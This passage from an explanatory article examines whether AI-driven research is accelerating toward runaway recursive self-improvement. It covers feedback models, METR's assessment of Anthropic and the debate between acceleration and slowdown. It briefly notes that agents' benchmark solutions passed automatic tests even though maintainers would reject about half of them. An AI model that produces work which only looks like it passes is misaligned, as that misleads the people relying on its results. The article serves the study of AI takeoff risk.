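| 4 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

A minimum time per generation therefore doesn't stop the acceleration at *r* = 1.5. Each generation of researchers gets more done in its six months, so the steps get bigger instead of more frequent. But the model no longer predicts infinitely many doublings within 29 months, and people have six months between steps to notice what is happening.

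Companies could also shorten the training. A method that is twice as efficient can produce a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time, so faster generations use up part of the gain. Let *R* be the total research so far, *S* = *R*^*r* the software quality, *D* the time a doubling takes, and *A* the research speed of the current AI. Suppose the company always keeps training time in proportion to *D*, and that *A* is proportional to the quality of the software multiplied by the training time. Then

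$$A\propto S\,D,\qquad D\propto\frac{R}{A}\quad\Rightarrow\quad D\propto R^{(1-r)/2}$$

Without retraining, *D* would be proportional to *R*^(1−*r*). Retraining halves the exponent but doesn't change its sign, so progress still speeds up whenever *r* is above 1. At *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last with retraining, compared with 0.79 without it. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 38 months instead of 26.

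Davidson studied this question for Forethought in 2025 and similarly concluded that the need to retrain would slow an acceleration but probably wouldn't prevent one. This argument applies only to delays that better software can shorten. Peter Bentley's demand for exhaustive real-world testing is a stronger objection. If a company has to watch a new model at work for three months before trusting it to work on the next one, better training methods won't shorten the wait.

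### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has gathered the most detailed evidence from an AI company. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reports. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

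The estimated speedup depends on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across other reasonable analyses. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR judges overall that the rate of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

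METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but considers this share very uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2.

The AI mostly works as an assistant. METR believes it can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". This fits the looser definitions of recursive self-improvement but not Anthropic's strict one.

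METR also looked for limits on algorithms, data and computing that would hold back progress over the next 12 months, and found no evidence of significant ones. This finding is directly relevant to O'Shei's objection because it covers computing for experiments. But METR isn't confident in it, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in.

### How far to trust the assessment

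Readers can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR writes that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Some of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. According to KSL, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which he promised a report with the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

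Anthropic estimated a smaller research speedup from AI than an outside reviewer did, even though a company about to sell shares to the public has a reason to exaggerate its progress. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report described its research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. METR thinks that report understated the acceleration, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

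A bigger problem is that the index's benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, and scores on such tasks can overstate a model's usefulness. In March 2026, METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' SWE-bench solutions that passed the automatic tests. Anthropic's models are also getting close to the maximum score on more of the index's benchmarks. Nobody can calculate *r* from the 1.9, because an index point doesn't represent a doubling of software quality.

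The staff's own estimates are even weaker evidence. In informal polls, employees put the productivity gain from Anthropic's best internal model at about 12 times, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR gives these answers little weight because people put little effort into them, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey, writing in May that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

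### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Even so, a twelvefold gain for individuals doesn't obviously conflict with a doubling overall. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, explains why in a post on her blog, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works backwards from the doubled rate in three steps.

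Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast as before to double the total rate of progress. For example, if each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two units to four requires three from methods, because compute still contributes only one. Cotra allows for a speed-up of 2 to 3 times.

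Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that, with no extra computing for experiments, progress speeds up only by the square root of the speed-up in labour. Finding methods 2 to 3 times faster would therefore require labour to speed up 4 to 9 times.

Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips. When progress is twice as fast, the easy ideas run out sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new rate. Cotra roughly estimates that after several months, researchers need to be about ten times as fast to maintain it.

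Cotra notes that this is close to the twelvefold figure from the polls. The match is less impressive than it looks, because slightly different assumptions could have given 4 or 20. Tenfold acceleration is also very hard to reach. Researchers can't be working that fast if they used to spend more than a tenth of their time on work that they still have to do and that AI hasn't sped up. The true acceleration could instead be closer to 1.3, which would require much less help from AI.

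### A doubled rate without a runaway

Faster progress doesn't by itself show that the process can sustain its own acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 entry by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham in METR's *Notes*, introduces a paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough to do so. A simple version of the question shows why the doubled rate doesn't answer it.

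In practice, the number of chips isn't fixed. Suppose research would double once a year just because companies buy more chips. Better software then adds to this growth by making the AI researchers faster. Let *f* be the strength of the feedback, meaning the percentage by which research speeds up when total research grows by 1%. In the simplest model, *f* is equal to *r*. Under the square-root rule, if better software doesn't make experiments cheaper, it is *r*/2. As long as *f* is below 1, growth eventually settles at

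$$\text{growth with feedback}=\frac{\text{growth without feedback}}{1-f}$$

With *f* = 0.5, progress becomes twice as fast and stays at that rate as long as the supply of chips keeps growing. With *f* = 0.7, it becomes 3.3 times as fast. The formula breaks down only when *f* reaches 1, because progress then keeps accelerating even if nobody adds another chip.

An observed doubling could therefore come from feedback of 0.5 that has run its course, or it could be an early stage of growth with no apparent upper limit. The two look the same when the rate passes 2.

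### The case for acceleration

The best argument from people who expect further acceleration is that the rate doubled while AI was still mainly an assistant. If the remaining human work shrinks, research can go faster, and each new model can do more of the work on the next. METR found no limit that would clearly stop this within a year. Cotra thinks it is reasonable to expect by default that researchers will keep getting faster, and calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

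The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion, and points out that informed observers had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

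Todd had been more sceptical earlier in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model did unusually well. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests, among other explanations, that Mythos was unusually large and so brought future gains forward. Todd thought this more plausible than a feedback loop among researchers. METR's finding about training compute counts against the size explanation for the year as a whole.

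These extrapolations assume that the acceleration continues, which is the point in dispute. A year of data from one company provides little evidence about how the rate is changing. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

### The case for a slowdown

The sceptics with the best case accept that AI speeds up research. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open language models, calls the process "lossy self-improvement". Models help to build their successors, but friction reduces the gain each time, so the loop doesn't lead to runaway improvement. In the model above, *f* can be well above zero and still be below 1.

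The gains could be lost in several ways. Agents may write code faster than people can decide which results to believe. Additional agents may propose the same obvious ideas. Scores may rise on tasks with clear answers while choosing a good research question remains slow. The hyperagent experiments had the same gap, since people chose the tasks and the tests. Bentley raises hardware as another obstacle, because new chips require factories, which take years to build however good the software is.

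Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled over the past year despite friction, so the sceptics can't justify predicting a slowdown just by naming many sources of friction. They need to show that the friction will grow, or that the feedback is already close to its full effect.

### Measurements that could decide between them

The disagreement comes down to a handful of quantities, and most of them are measurable:

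| Measurement | Result that favours acceleration | Result that favours a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Software gains from more research at fixed computing | Enough to raise research speed by at least as much | Too small to do so |
| Effect of more AI labour with the same computing for experiments | Research speeds up almost in proportion | Experiments wait longer for chips |
| Research time that still needs a person | Keeps falling | Levels off |
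| Time between useful generations | Falls as training gets more efficient | Stays at a minimum set by testing or data |
| Rate of progress in successive periods, after allowing for extra computing | Keeps rising | Settles at a new level or falls |

A company could measure the effect of computing fairly directly by giving some research teams twice the AI budget and others twice the computing for experiments, then comparing what they find over the next few months. The results would help show whether the square-root rule is roughly right, which matters a great deal for Cotra's estimate and for the threshold on *r*.

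The most direct test is whether the rate of progress rises over time, but that needs more data. METR's 1.9 is a single rate for the whole year. A steady 1.9 would fit a one-time gain from AI assistance, while a rise from 1.4 to 2.4 would suggest compounding. The interval for the full year is 1.5 to 2.8, so the scores for each half are too noisy to distinguish the two, and benchmarks near their maximum will make the next year harder to measure. The internal measures of algorithmic progress that Anthropic redacted might already favour one of them.
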